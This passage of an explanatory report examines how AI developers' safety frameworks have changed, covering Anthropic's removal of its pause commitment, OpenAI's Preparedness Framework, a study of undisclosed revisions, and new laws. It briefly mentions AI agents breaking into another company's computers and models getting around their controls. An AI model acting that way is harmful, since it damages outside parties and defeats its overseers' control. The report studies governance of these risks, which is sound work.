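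Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the pause commitment with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also made some promises that depend on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
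| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions do not cover the most likely hard case, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are poor. They also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help create new biological weapons, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it would decide that at the time.

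OpenAI's framework has changed in a similar direction. Its original version barred the company from training a model whose risk remained critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, called the second version "a rather large retreat" because it made clear that OpenAI would release High and perhaps even Critical models once it had added safeguards. The commentary also conceded that little had changed in practice, since safeguards had always been one way to reduce risk. OpenAI has since released Astra, a Critical model, as the commentary had suggested it might.

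Under its competitor clause, OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may relax them only after rigorously confirming that a rival has been less careful with an equally dangerous model. Anthropic starts with a lower set of commitments and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's version probably puts more pressure on the company, because having to announce lower standards is more embarrassing than never raising them. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its September announcement about Astra.

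### Does a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem, in which each company would be safer if all held back, but none gains by holding back alone. It argues that a careful developer that paused alone would lose the means to do safety research and influence policy.

The benefit of pausing alone depends largely on how far behind competitors are. Suppose releasing a model with unfinished safeguards would lead to four more successful attacks a year. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, most attackers will use that one, and the pause prevents almost no attacks. If the rival is six months behind, pausing until it catches up prevents about two attacks and gives the developer six months to finish its safeguards.

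The argument is much weaker for unauthorised actions. If a developer's agents break into another company's computers, the break-in is no less harmful because a rival is careless. OpenAI paused training over this kind of danger after the Hugging Face break-in, which would have justified the pause whatever its competitors were doing.

Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results were too ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, which was enough to justify precautions at Anthropic but not to convince anyone else. Meanwhile, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards the old policy pointed to were also more than any single company could achieve. RAND had concluded in a report that security against the most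 capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The pause commitment also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a drawback of if-then commitments, and removing the pause makes it easier for Anthropic to judge honestly whether a model has crossed one. But finding that it has also does less to protect people when the finding no longer triggers a pause.

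The obvious objection is that a promise to pause does not bind a company that can drop it under pressure. A company most needs a written commitment when a competitor is about to launch and investors are impatient, which is when the exceptions apply. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

Williams and Freund take the objection seriously but on balance favour the change. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because Anthropic now publishes its reasons for going ahead. They also list the change's drawbacks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic considered the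 danger serious. Other companies may now weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither would put the company far behind, so it could keep both under the pressure that made it give up the pause.

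### How the promises change

A commitment is also worth less if a company can weaken it without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or changelog would have learned of it.

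Eight of the revisions came with such an account. These eight revisions contained 392 important changes. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes and described another 34% only in general terms, for example by reporting that the safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without listing which ones. Readers could therefore identify only about a third of the changes from the companies' accounts.

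Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 important changes. In its account of them, Anthropic clearly identified 28, described 31 in general terms and omitted 27. One of the omitted changes was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a changelog of twelve items for the 42 changes in its second framework. The changelog left out the replacement of a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about outside testing. Google reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for faster AI research.

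When companies altered or removed existing commitments, 75% of the changes weakened them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to just under half. That is less alarming, but a new promise to publish a report doesn't necessarily make up for a lost promise to pause. Weakening a commitment can also be a reasonable correction.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. If the direction of a change made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the finding is fairly strong but not conclusive.

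The direction of the finding is more certain than the exact percentages. Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes and to check the coding, and no other person coded them independently. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change clearly or only in general terms. They agreed much more about whether the account had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%.

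A marked-up copy showing every edit solves most of this problem. The one Anthropic published for version 3.1 showed all five important changes, while the accompanying summaries left out two. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

The twelve frameworks scored poorly even before the 2026 revisions. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded them against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

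The largest gap was in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Companies could close much of that gap without a scientific breakthrough, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor is far easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe. The study scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Anthropic's score of 34% was for a policy it has since replaced.

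### What the law adds

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now turn parts of these voluntary policies into duties.

| Law | What the developer must do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
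| The EU's code of practice | Reassess the framework at least once a year; send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why it changed | Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act |

None of these rules requires a developer to promise a pause. California requires a company to follow its framework as currently written, so a company can remove a commitment by publishing the new text with a justification, which can be as general as the accounts Zhu studied. In Zhu's sample, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, but with only three revisions in one period and five in the other, the sample is too small to show whether the law made a difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every important change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

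Companies have also begun to separate the documents they write to comply with the law from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework for compliance and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If a regulator treated only the compliance document as binding, a company could break its better-known voluntary promises without breaking the law.

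A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard even a written commitment can be to enforce. The model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

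The framework's text favours the complaint. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in a neighbouring column that describes the risk. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to get around its controls. But a company that finds an ambiguity like this should correct the text before the release, when it can't be accused of choosing the convenient reading. It is also legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

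Governments have some power to stop a model. The US order in June took Fable 5 off the market within hours, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But these powers mostly apply once a model is on sale, and the Astra case was mainly about what OpenAI was doing before release.

In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Such a law would answer Anthropic's collective-action argument better than any company policy can, because competitors in the same country would have to stop too, though it would do less about developers abroad. It would also have to specify whether blocking training requires proof of danger or continuing it requires proof of safety. In early August, nobody could show whether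 Astra was Critical, so a regulator would have had to let the training continue under the first standard but could have stopped it under the second.
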